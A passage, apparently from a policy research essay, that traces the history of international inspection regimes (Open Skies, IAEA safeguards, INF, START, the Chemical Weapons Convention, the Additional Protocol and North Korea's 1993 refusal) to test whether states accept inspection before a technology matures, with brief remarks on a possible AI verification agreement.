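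There is much less evidence that the early offer made Soviet leaders more willing to accept flights. Boulden found that the proposal received little attention between the early 1960s and 1989, and Pravda called the revived proposal one of several "offers from the past". In 1990 Soviet negotiators repeated a 1955 demand that the agreement cover American bases abroad. Their insistence on using Soviet planes resembled a 1958 plan under which inspectors would have photographed only their own country. Jones attributes the main compromises to bargaining in the 1990s, not to anything the two sides had settled in the 1950s.

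A closer precedent was the Stockholm agreement of 1986, which allowed ground and air inspections of military activities in Europe, with a host-country official accompanying each team. Soviet leaders accepted it during the same political opening that led to the on-site missile inspections of 1987. Later negotiators took a name and a sketch of the procedures from the 1955 offer, but they had to win Soviet consent from scratch.

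### Did satellites make the treaty acceptable?

Most American analysts in 1992 thought the flights would reveal little that satellites did not. They also saw little danger in letting the flights cross the United States, because Russian satellites could already take more detailed images than the treaty's cameras. That helps explain why the Senate approved the treaty easily.

It explains Russian consent less well, because Soviet negotiators in 1990 still tried to keep planes away from some sites. They had some reason to, since aircraft can fly beneath cloud and linger over an area, which most satellites cannot do. The flights also gave images to countries with no satellites of their own. A clear photograph of a Russian base could be new to Norway or Poland even if the United States had held a better one for years. Governments could also publish the images without exposing a secret source.

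Satellites probably made the treaty easier to accept, but they cannot have been enough on their own. The larger change between the failed talks of 1990 and the signing in 1992 was the collapse of the Soviet state. Nobody can tell whether a more open government in Moscow would have accepted the flights in 1955, before satellites existed.

The same satellites made the treaty easier to abandon, because the United States and Russia could each leave and still watch the other from space. Eleven European governments, some without satellites of their own, publicly regretted the American decision and called the treaty useful, but they could not make either power stay.

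## IAEA safeguards: inspection rights before inspection methods, 1953–1972

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The plan became known as Atoms for Peace and led to the creation of the IAEA. He did not explicitly mention safeguards, according to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a background paper for the 1956 conference on the agency's founding treaty. He recommended the plan partly because it could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of a worldwide inspection system, which governments had failed to agree on after the Baruch Plan.

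The Soviet Union quickly found the weak point. In April 1954 Molotov gave Dulles a memorandum objecting that reactors that generate electricity also produce material for weapons. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, quotes the American diplomat Gerard Smith, who had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When Soviet officials asked how the United States would prevent this, the best answer Smith and his colleagues had was that "ways could be found". (Fischer helped negotiate the founding treaty and then worked at the agency for more than twenty years, so his history is an insider's.)

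American officials were still looking for those ways two years later. They considered adding strongly radioactive material to nuclear fuel to make it easier to monitor, but this proved unworkable. One task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission considered whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace, but decided against it because less careful suppliers would take the country's place. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of a book by the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, says that negotiators struggled to explain how inspection would work in practice. Developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted to keep nuclear technology from them.

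### What Article XII allowed

Eight Western and uranium-producing countries began drafting the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, in early 1955. The Soviet Union joined the talks that July and pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235. India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia joined in February 1956, and by April the twelve countries had a nearly final text. The United States supplied most of the language on inspection, copying it from the agreements it was then making with individual buyers of American reactors.

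Article XII of the IAEA Statute lets the agency examine the design of a reactor or other plant to check that it will serve no military purpose and that inspectors will be able to inspect it. The agency can also require operating records and reports, and send inspectors who have "access at all times to all places and data and to any person" whose job involves the safeguarded items. The host can insist on escorts, but they must not delay the inspectors. If the agency's board finds a violation, it reports the state to the Security Council, and it can cut off assistance and ask for its material back.

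These powers were almost as broad as the free entry and exit Baruch had wanted. But they applied only to projects that the agency assisted or that governments asked it to inspect, so a country could join and never admit an inspector. The article also left out nearly everything an inspector would need to know, such as how often to visit, what to measure and how much missing material should cause alarm.

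India fought these powers hardest. Its chief negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to a clause letting the agency take custody of surplus plutonium, because it would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they helped. India also wanted to exempt natural uranium, which it planned to use in its own reactor. It disliked the rule that inspection would follow nuclear material through each later use, since a country that accepted help once might never be free of inspectors. Several developing countries compared the system to colonialism.

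India proposed leaving safeguards until the agency was running and could negotiate them case by case. The United States refused, taking what the National Security Archive calls a "no retreat" approach. India did win a phrase limiting the agency's powers to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement", and France and Switzerland worked out a compromise on plutonium. The Soviet Union generally sided with those who wanted a smaller and cheaper agency, and joined despite its "complete skepticism" that the agency would be effective.

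At the final conference, Thailand proposed a clause allowing any state to request inspection of its own nuclear activities. The idea apparently came from the United States. Some delegates thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would ask to be inspected. The drafting committee, working late at night, did not specify who would pay for the inspections. The conference accepted the clause, which later became a legal basis for inspecting most of the world's nuclear industry.

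### The supply bargain

Eighty-one countries approved the Statute in October 1956, mainly because they expected to gain from it. Uranium was scarce, and many governments hoped nuclear power would make them rich. The agency would help them get fuel, reactors and training, and those that took its help would accept its inspectors. At the end of the conference, the United States promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235. Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (Wilson Center) argues that this double role as supplier and inspector was pivotal to the agency's legitimacy.

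The supply side of the bargain largely failed because countries with reactors to sell preferred to deal with buyers directly. Many members of the US Congress wanted to choose who received American material. By the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries, under which US officials did any inspecting. The Soviet Union asked buyers only to promise peaceful use and return the spent fuel. Few projects came to the IAEA, so it had almost nothing to inspect despite its broad right of inspection.

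The IAEA's biggest loss was Western Europe. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply nuclear plants and fuel to Euratom, the atomic agency of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, and to let Euratom check how its own members used them. The IAEA's first director general, Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower. The American representative on the agency's board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a united Western Europe. The deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. It also gave the Soviet Union less reason to support the IAEA, which could no longer provide it with information about the West German nuclear industry.

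### From one reactor to a general system

In June 1958 the board rejected, by 17 votes to 6, an Indian proposal to delay setting up a safeguards division. Japan then asked the agency for natural uranium for a research reactor, and Canada in effect donated it. Fischer says both countries wanted to break the deadlock over safeguards. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the board approved safeguards rules for this one reactor.

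Governments could not go through this for every shipment, so the board adopted a general system in January 1961. It covered reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research reactors. The Rising Powers Initiative describes it as the first common standard for inspections. The United States needed such a standard before it could transfer its own inspections to the IAEA.

A second set of rules, adopted that June, covered the inspectors' conduct. Inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice, including their names, and the host country could reject any of them. It could also choose where they crossed the border and which routes they took. These rules fell far short of access at all times. Fischer recalls that many governments were shocked at the idea of admitting foreigners to what were then their most advanced industrial sites. The agency made its first inspection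 in 1962, at a tiny research reactor in Norway, five years after the Statute came into force. The same year, the United States arranged to open four of its reactors so that inspectors could try out their procedures.

In 1963 the board agreed to extend the system to reactors of any size, and it gave final approval in February 1964. India was by then buying power reactors from Canada and the United States, and it did not object. The Soviet Union's change of position was more surprising. In June 1963 its delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, told the board that his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task, which contradicted its earlier position.

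Relations between the superpowers had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had come to regret helping China towards a bomb. Fischer thinks the Soviet Union supported inspections mainly because it feared West Germany's growing nuclear programme. This seems likely, because stronger inspections would restrain countries such as West Germany while Soviet plants remained exempt. It was much easier for the Soviet Union to support inspections of other countries than to accept them itself.

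With both superpowers in favour, the work went faster. The board adopted a simpler system in 1965 and extended it to reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. The rules, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), tied the number of inspections to the amount of nuclear material, measured in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For enriched uranium, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne enriched to 3% counts as 1,000 × 0.03², or 0.9. A reactor with up to one effective kilogram needed no routine inspections, and one with more than 60 was open to inspectors at all times.

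The United States began to insist on IAEA inspection whenever it made or renewed a supply agreement, except with Euratom. Every partner but Japan objected at first, because they knew and liked the American inspectors, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. They gave in because they still depended on American supplies. In September 1963 Japan placed all its American-supplied plants and fuel under IAEA inspection, including two large reactors. By June 1964 the IAEA had agreements covering 36 reactors in 11 countries, and six years later it had agreements with 32 countries, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

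This method worked only on countries that needed a supplier who cared about inspection. In 1962 and 1963, Israel and South Africa told the IAEA about deliveries of ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel. Israel promised to use it peacefully, but no inspectors checked.

### The fight over Article III

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities, including those developed without foreign help. In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006), George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, calls this the biggest issue still open in 1966.

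The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspections in every Euratom country except France, which already had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy refused, partly because the inspectors might be Soviet citizens. Industrial countries also feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. Under the first American draft, in August 1965, countries would only have had to help apply "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards", so Euratom could have gone on inspecting itself. The next draft, in 1966, left out inspection.

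An official at the US arms control agency suggested treating Euratom's inspectors as a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's as outside accountants who checked the books. West Germany and Italy were not persuaded. In Geneva, Bunn discussed the idea informally with Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation. Timerbaev proposed that countries could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states", which would allow Euratom to negotiate for its members without the treaty naming it. Neither team had permission to change its government's position, so each reported the resulting draft to its own government as the other side's. The draft, with some changes, went to the Geneva disarmament conference in January 1968.

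Under Article III, the countries with nuclear weapons did not have to admit any inspectors. To soften the complaint that this gave their industries an unfair advantage, the United States and Britain offered to place civil plants under IAEA safeguards. The offers were voluntary and excluded military work, so they could show that commercial plants could operate under inspection, but not that a nuclear power would open its weapons programme to inspectors. The Soviet Union made no such offer at the time and refused inspections even of its civil plants.

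The treaty's vague wording on Euratom postponed the argument. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty but did not ratify it until they knew exactly what inspectors would be allowed to do, which gave them leverage in the next negotiation.

### What the model agreement gave and gave up

The IAEA's board set up a committee in April 1970 to write a standard agreement for countries joining the NPT. Forty-eight countries took part. The United States, the Soviet Union and Canada wanted strong rights of access, while the leading industrial countries without nuclear weapons wanted to limit those rights. The committee finished in March 1971, and the board promptly approved its text. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is a corrected reprint of that text.

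The main advance of the model safeguards agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty was to require a country to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Earlier agreements usually covered only particular plants or shipments, though Mexico had accepted coverage similar to the new agreement's in 1968, under a treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America. In return for this wider coverage, inspectors lost much of their freedom inside each plant. On routine visits they could see the accounting records, but could go only to agreed "strategic points" to measure or watch the flow of material.

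| | 1965–68 system | 1971 model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Plants, equipment and material placed under safeguards | All nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| **Routine access** | Safeguarded material and plants | Strategic points and records |
| **Large power reactor** | Open at all times above 60 effective kilograms | On average, up to two months of one inspector's work a year |
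| **Large reprocessing plant** | Open at all times above 5 effective kilograms a year | Up to 30√E days of inspectors' work a year, but at least 1.5 working years |

In the last row, E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant handling 900 effective kilograms could be inspected for at most 30 × 30, or 900 inspector-days a year. These figures are upper limits, and under both systems the agency had to keep inspections to the minimum it needed. The strategic points were supposed to include every place necessary for the job, but inspectors no longer had the right to look around beyond them.

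Several clauses were meant to prevent industrial spying. A country could keep sensitive designs on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. It could also ask for a boundary around a secret process, so that inspectors measured what went in and came out without seeing what happened inside. This early form of managed access was possible because inspectors were looking for missing material and did not need to know how a plant worked.

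### Balancing the books

The IAEA had the right to inspect before it had the method behind these rules. Between 1967 and 1969, experts working for the agency developed the idea of the "material balance area", a plant or part of a plant where operators measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves. Operators also measure the material present at the end of each period. The difference between this measurement and the amount in their records is the "material unaccounted for".

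Take an imaginary plant that makes fuel from plutonium:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Stock measured at the start | 200 |
| Received, by the suppliers' figures | + 800 |
| Shipped out | − 750 |
| **Stock according to the books** | **250** |
| Correction because the plant measured only 799 kg on arrival | − 1 |
| **Corrected book stock** | **249** |
| Stock measured at the end | − 246 |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **3** |

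The 3-kilogram shortfall may have appeared without anyone removing plutonium. Plutonium sticks to pipes, and weighing and chemical sampling are never exact. If the measurement errors in this balance have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, errors alone would produce a gap of at least 3 kilograms, in either direction, about 13% of the time. Inspectors would therefore have little reason to accuse anyone.

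Matthew Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives 8 kilograms of plutonium as the "significant quantity" whose loss the system is meant to detect in time. At a plant where measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, inspectors who investigate any shortage above 4 kilograms will notice an 8-kilogram loss about 98% of the time. At a plant ten times larger, with the same percentage accuracy, the standard deviation is 20 kilograms, and the threshold must rise to 40 kilograms to keep false alarms equally rare. Inspectors would then notice an 8-kilogram loss only about 5% of the time.

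Accounting therefore got weaker as plants got bigger. Seals and cameras could help, and the model agreement provided for seals and surveillance. In 1967 the agency had tested its methods at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, where ten inspectors followed ten tonnes of used fuel and could not account for less than 0.3% of the material. That was reassuring for low-enriched uranium, but 0.3% of the 8,000 kilograms of plutonium entering the larger hypothetical plant would be 24 kilograms, or three significant quantities.

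### How much the early right achieved

The IAEA is the best example so far of a right to inspect that came before the methods. Governments gave the agency its powers in 1956, and by 1971 it had a workable method for inspecting a whole country's nuclear industry. In the early years, many people regarded its inspections as a "holding operation" until a disarmament treaty, according to the Rising Powers Initiative. The agency's founders "neither envisioned, nor explicitly excluded" the job it took on under the NPT (Roehrlich, quoted by the Toynbee Prize Foundation, 2024). When the superpowers needed inspectors for that treaty, the IAEA had the only international system that both had helped create. Building a new one while also arguing about Euratom would have been harder.

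But early approval of the Statute committed countries to little, because each still had to sign its own safeguards agreement. Countries usually signed to get fuel or reactors, or to join the NPT. The Euratom countries bargained until 1973 to keep their own inspectors in the lead. They had first wanted the IAEA only to spot-check Euratom's work. The IAEA refused, and the two agencies agreed that both would inspect, with Euratom spending more days at each plant. The agreement came into force in February 1977, more than twenty years after the conference on the Statute. Japan's followed that December, after it had secured similar terms.

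Japan offers a test of whether resistance to inspection grows with a technology's value. In 1958, with almost no nuclear industry, it volunteered to place its American-supplied programme under IAEA inspection. By 1970 it was planning a large industry and argued that the agency should check only how Japan ran its own controls. That fits the timing argument, but the proposed inspections had also expanded from some imported reactors to the entire country, and Japan did not want stricter terms than its European competitors. India became less resistant over time. It fought inspection when it had little to inspect, but did not block the extension to large reactors when it wanted to buy some.

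The United States and the Soviet Union pushed hardest for inspection but carried little of the burden. They could demand strict rules in 1970 because the NPT did not apply those rules to them. This history therefore gives little reason to expect that leading powers will admit inspectors to their most valuable programmes, as the United States and China would have to do under an agreement on AI.

The compromise also limited what inspectors could find out. On routine visits, they checked material at places the host had declared. The IAEA could request a "special inspection" if it thought the host's information was inadequate, but it had to consult the host first. If they disagreed, the board could demand urgent action. Much of the broad access promised in 1956 now depended on this rarely used clause. Ozga concludes that the weaker system won broad acceptance but could not reassure everyone,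 and that some governments took measures of their own as a result.

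## Inspection accepted late, 1986–1997

The best evidence against the timing argument is that governments agreed to the most intrusive inspections of the Cold War era decades after the weapons had matured. American inspectors first entered Soviet missile bases in 1988, almost thirty years after the Soviet Union began aiming nuclear missiles at Western Europe. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, but a ban checked by inspectors took effect only in 1997. That same year, 52 years after Hiroshima, the IAEA's board approved rules that gave its inspectors access to undeclared places.

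### An American demand and a Soviet yes

The first small step was the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, in which 35 states accepted that another country could send four officers to inspect a large military exercise and that the host could not refuse them. There were five such inspections in 1987, one of them American, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter from a history of the American inspection agency.

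On 12 March 1987 the United States proposed much stronger inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, then under negotiation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that each side would keep about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's missile sites. Inspectors could also visit any suspect site on short notice, and the host could not refuse. An American official conceded that the Soviet Union could ask to see CIA headquarters, but said the United States would then ask to see the KGB's. Few officials expected Moscow to accept the whole package.

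In April Gorbachev offered US Secretary of State George Shultz verification that went beyond the American proposal, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which has published records from both sides. In July he agreed to scrap the missiles worldwide. The earlier plan would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe.

In late August the United States dropped its demand for permanent inspectors at missile plants and sought strict limits on visits to suspect sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reports that the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy had opposed challenge inspections where Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany did not want them near their own bases. Time reported that some hard-liners had liked the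 original terms because they expected Moscow to reject them. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile factory "drove our people up the wall".

The administration's official explanation was that a complete ban needed less inspection than a limit of 100 warheads. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), written for the Senate, says that officials reconsidered after the Soviet concession in July and weighed the benefits of visiting suspect sites against Soviet access to sensitive or private property. But officials told the Los Angeles Times at the time that the objections from agencies and allies were the main reason and the complete ban was secondary. Their account is more convincing, because a ban on missiles did not make a nuclear weapons laboratory any less secret.

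Paul Nitze, who had led the earlier missile talks, acknowledged in a speech that December that only "anytime, anywhere" inspections would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that giving Soviet inspectors that right in the United States was not in American interests. He thought weaker inspections were good enough because the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles or train crews to use them without the United States noticing. The speech is filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

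The United States had been proposing on-site inspection for more than thirty years, but it had rarely had to consider what inspectors might see at home because it could usually count on the Soviets to refuse. Its agencies worked out the drawbacks only when Soviet inspectors might actually come. A government's support for inspection is therefore weak evidence that it would agree to be inspected, until another government accepts the offer.

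The same caution applies to the Soviet offer. The National Security Archive emphasises how far Moscow was willing to go, but the American agency's account describes more resistance over details. The agency wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so it had reason to present the terms as American victories. In its account, Soviet negotiators at first rejected short-notice visits and assumed that inspectors would only count the missiles their hosts showed them. They eventually agreed to let inspectors look inside any structure or container at a declared site if it was big enough to hide a missile or launcher. Nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have let inspectors go anywhere, because the United States stopped asking for that.

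### Inspecting the missiles

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Reagan ordered the creation of an inspection agency on 15 January 1988, and its first team reached a Soviet base on 1 July.

The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* contains the rules for each kind of visit, and the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts the visits up to June 1994:

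| Inspection | Purpose | American visits | Soviet or Russian visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Check each side's declared numbers, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | 117 | 34 |
| **Elimination** | Watch the host destroy missiles and launchers | 137 | 109 |
| **Closeout** | Confirm that a base has shut, within 60 days of the scheduled date | 100 | 27 |
| **Short-notice** | Recheck current and former sites | 105 | 105 |

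The Soviet Union received more visits because it had declared 133 sites, against 31 for the United States and its allies.

For a short-notice inspection, the team flew to an agreed point of entry and had up to 24 hours to name the site. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, and the inspection could last up to 24 hours. Each side could make 20 such inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. By June 1994, both sides had used all 105 inspections the quotas had allowed up to then.

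A Soviet proposal brought permanent monitoring at factory gates back into the treaty. In October 1987 Soviet officials disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, looked like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile they could go on building. Because inspectors could not easily tell the two stages apart by eye, Moscow offered to let Americans watch the gates of the Votkinsk factory, where the SS-25 was assembled. In return, the United States opened a plant at Magna, Utah, to Soviet inspectors. Each side could station 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They could use imaging equipment on every missile canister that left and open eight canisters a year to measure the stages inside.

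The United States monitored the SS-25 bases by satellite. Up to six times a year, it could ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at one base within six hours and move the missiles outside, in view of the satellites.

Over 13 years the United States made 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors made 540, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Together they destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union, with new points of entry in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, so the late consent to inspection proved quite durable. But the right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, although the ban was permanent. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, neither side could send inspectors under the treaty, and the United States left it in August 2019.

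START I, signed in July 1991, extended inspection to the long-range missiles and bombers that both countries relied on most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists 12 kinds of inspection and permanent monitoring at factories. Each year, each country could make 10 visits to check that missiles carried no more warheads than declared, three to closed sites, and 15 to update the declared figures or visit a suspect site. But "suspect sites" meant places on a list both governments had agreed in advance. Even after the success of the INF inspections, neither country gave the other a general right to inspect any site it found suspicious.

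### Chemical weapons and managed access

American policy on chemical weapons followed a similar path. In 1984 the United States proposed a worldwide ban with inspection on demand. By December 1987, when Nitze gave his speech, the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to challenge inspections that no host could refuse. Nitze welcomed this but listed the protection of unrelated secrets among the unsolved problems. In 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed giving hosts more time and more control over what inspectors saw.

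Chemical plants were particularly hard to inspect because the same equipment can make pesticides or nerve agents, and companies keep their processes secret. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at working plants and reported the results to negotiators in Geneva. Companies learned which records an inspector needed and which details they could safely withhold. Several of the safeguards they wanted are in the final text, including an annex on confidentiality and separate agreements on how inspectors will work at particular plants. Britain also rehearsed challenge inspections at its military sites, where officials practised covering secret equipment while still answering the inspectors' question. These rehearsals helped produce the rules on managed access.

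The trials are the best evidence from this period for developing methods first. They required no new device. Companies and officials learned through practice that inspectors could work with less information than either had assumed, and the industry's main associations supported the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Its inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), make routine visits to declared plants. Any member can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can block a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

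Suppose that the inspectors are coming to an undeclared factory and land at noon on a Monday. The convention's timetable would then run as follows:

1. **By midnight on Sunday**, the host has received notice of the inspection.
2. **By midnight on Monday**, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. **By noon on Tuesday**, it must propose another boundary if it objects to the one in the request.
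4. **By midnight on Tuesday**, it must bring the team to the boundary, where inspectors can watch the exits.
5. **By midnight on Friday**, 72 hours after the team reached the site, the two sides must agree on a boundary, or the host's version becomes final.
6. **By the same deadline**, the host must let the team inside. The inspection can last 84 hours.

Managed access applies once the team is inside. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds full access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

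The host therefore has up to five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. That is plenty of time to hide documents, but removing every trace of nerve agent from pipes and drains is much harder. An AI developer could stop a training run and delete the files within minutes, so this timetable would be far too slow for inspecting a datacentre.

The United States accepted a strong right of inspection under the convention, but its 1998 implementing law gives the country more protection than managed access does. The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention gives no member such a veto. Inspectors may not take samples out of the country for analysis. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

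Nobody requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although members accused each other of serious violations. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to analyse samples from England. A government that requests a challenge inspection may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and the accused country will appear innocent if inspectors find nothing. The convention's thousands of routine industrial inspections are strong evidence that companies can tolerate inspectors, but no government had tested the legal right to a challenge inspection.

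### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, report that some of the work had gone on in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting. The agency's inspectors had missed it largely because the 1971 model agreement confined them to agreed points in declared plants and gave them little information about the rest of the country.

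The IAEA made some changes under its existing powers. In 1992, for example, its board asked states to report a new nuclear plant when they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. Other changes needed new consent from states. After years of legal study, consultations and field trials, a committee of member states negotiated the Model Additional Protocol from July 1996 to April 1997, and the board approved it that May.

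The Protocol made three main changes. States that adopt it must declare much more, including nuclear fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the production of certain equipment, exports, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can go to any building on such a site, in some cases with two hours' notice. They can also ask to visit other places, declared or not, to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what the state has told them.

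The third change allows environmental sampling away from declared plants. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles that stick to them. A plant that enriches uranium leaves dust whose composition shows how far the enrichment went. If a state says it enriches uranium only to 5%, particles enriched to 60% show that its account is incomplete. This method also limits how much the state has to reveal, since inspectors don't need to study the machinery.

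Governments weakened the proposals to reduce costs and protect industry. The IAEA had once wanted reports on imports and exports, with checks on both. The Protocol requires regular reports only on exports and provides no systematic checks. Its lists also leave out equipment that has non-nuclear uses as well as nuclear ones. Among the states with nuclear weapons, the United States agreed to all the measures, with an exemption for national security, while China and Russia accepted only those concerning their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

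The Protocol was also voluntary. By March 2009, 90 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had brought it into force, while 159 had the older kind of agreement. Some of the states that most worried their neighbours had not brought the Protocol into force.

### Why governments agreed so late

The missile inspections depended mostly on political change in Moscow. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to make concessions that would not harm Soviet security, because Yakovlev thought a weakened Reagan administration would otherwise agree to nothing. Gorbachev wanted an early deal on medium-range missiles so that he could move on to halving the long-range arsenals, and he could offer inspection without much harm to his own plans. The technology was as sensitive as before, but Gorbachev had decided that an agreement mattered more than secrecy.

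The main cause of the Protocol was a shock, though Rosenthal and colleagues also credit American leadership and the IAEA's technical work. Defeat had left Iraq unable to influence the talks, and North Korea's nuclear programme added to the alarm. Good news, such as South Africa's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, also encouraged governments.

**Parity** was incomplete in both agreements, but governments still accepted inspection. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and opened four times as many sites to inspection. The two countries had equal rights, which made the uneven results easier to defend. The Protocol did not give governments equal rights, and those without nuclear weapons accepted it partly because the nuclear powers agreed to share some of the burden.

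These cases contradict the claim that states must accept inspection before a technology becomes valuable. They are weaker evidence about a technology whose value is still rising, because no government in this period opened a programme that it expected to give it a growing lead. INF inspectors examined missiles that both sides had agreed to destroy, and by the 1990s the United States and Russia were planning to get rid of their chemical weapons anyway. Most of the countries that accepted the Protocol had given up nuclear weapons long before. START I is the strongest counterexample because it covered weapons that both countries meant to keep, but even those weapons were falling in number.

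### The claim that the Protocol rested on the 1950s

A defender of the timing argument can reply that the Protocol added to existing safeguards agreements, which rest on the inspection powers governments gave the IAEA in 1956, so it was not really a late agreement. When Iraq's programme was discovered, the agency already had trained inspectors, a board that could act and agreements with most of the world.

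After 1991, the IAEA could, without new consent, demand earlier information about new plants, take environmental samples where inspectors already had access, and revive its neglected right to request special inspections. These powers were useful, but they did not let it require the wider declarations or routinely visit undeclared places. Those were the main remedies for what had gone wrong in Iraq, and each state was free to refuse them.

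The early agreements had also helped to create the problem, because Iraq could cite regular inspections as evidence of good behaviour while it built a secret programme nearby. Governments had promised broad access in 1956 but bargained it away in 1971, while still formally consenting to inspection. The Protocol restored part of that access.

The early right to inspect still saved time in the 1990s, since governments could repair an existing system instead of inventing one. But it cannot explain why they chose to repair it, because they also accepted missile and chemical inspections, which had no comparable foundation from the 1950s. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The same is true of missile verification, but there the intervals were short. The INF Treaty came 15 months after the Stockholm agreement, and START I came less than four years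 after the INF Treaty.

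## Inspection refused or withdrawn by capable states, 1993–2026

In February 1993, North Korea refused to let the IAEA visit two sites where the agency suspected there was nuclear waste. Since then, Iran and Russia have also shut out inspectors they once admitted, Brazil and India have limited what inspectors may see, and the United States has rejected an inspection system for biological weapons. All six had advanced programmes to protect, so their refusals seem to support the premise that states resist inspection more when a technology is more valuable. But a government may also refuse because it is breaking the rules, thinks them unfair, is in a dispute with whoever wants to inspect, or doubts that inspectors could find anything useful.

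### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It then showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted all of it in a single operation. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) describes how the agency's analysts found signs of several operations. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly from the same fuel. North Korea had evidently made more than it admitted, but nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

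Examining more nuclear waste might have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared structures of the kind used to store such waste. North Korea had disguised them with trees and other camouflage. IAEA officials briefly saw one of them in September 1992, later learned that it had a floor below ground, and asked to return and take samples. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party.

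On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection in North Korea, a rarely used power that had survived the compromise of 1971. The board supported him. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

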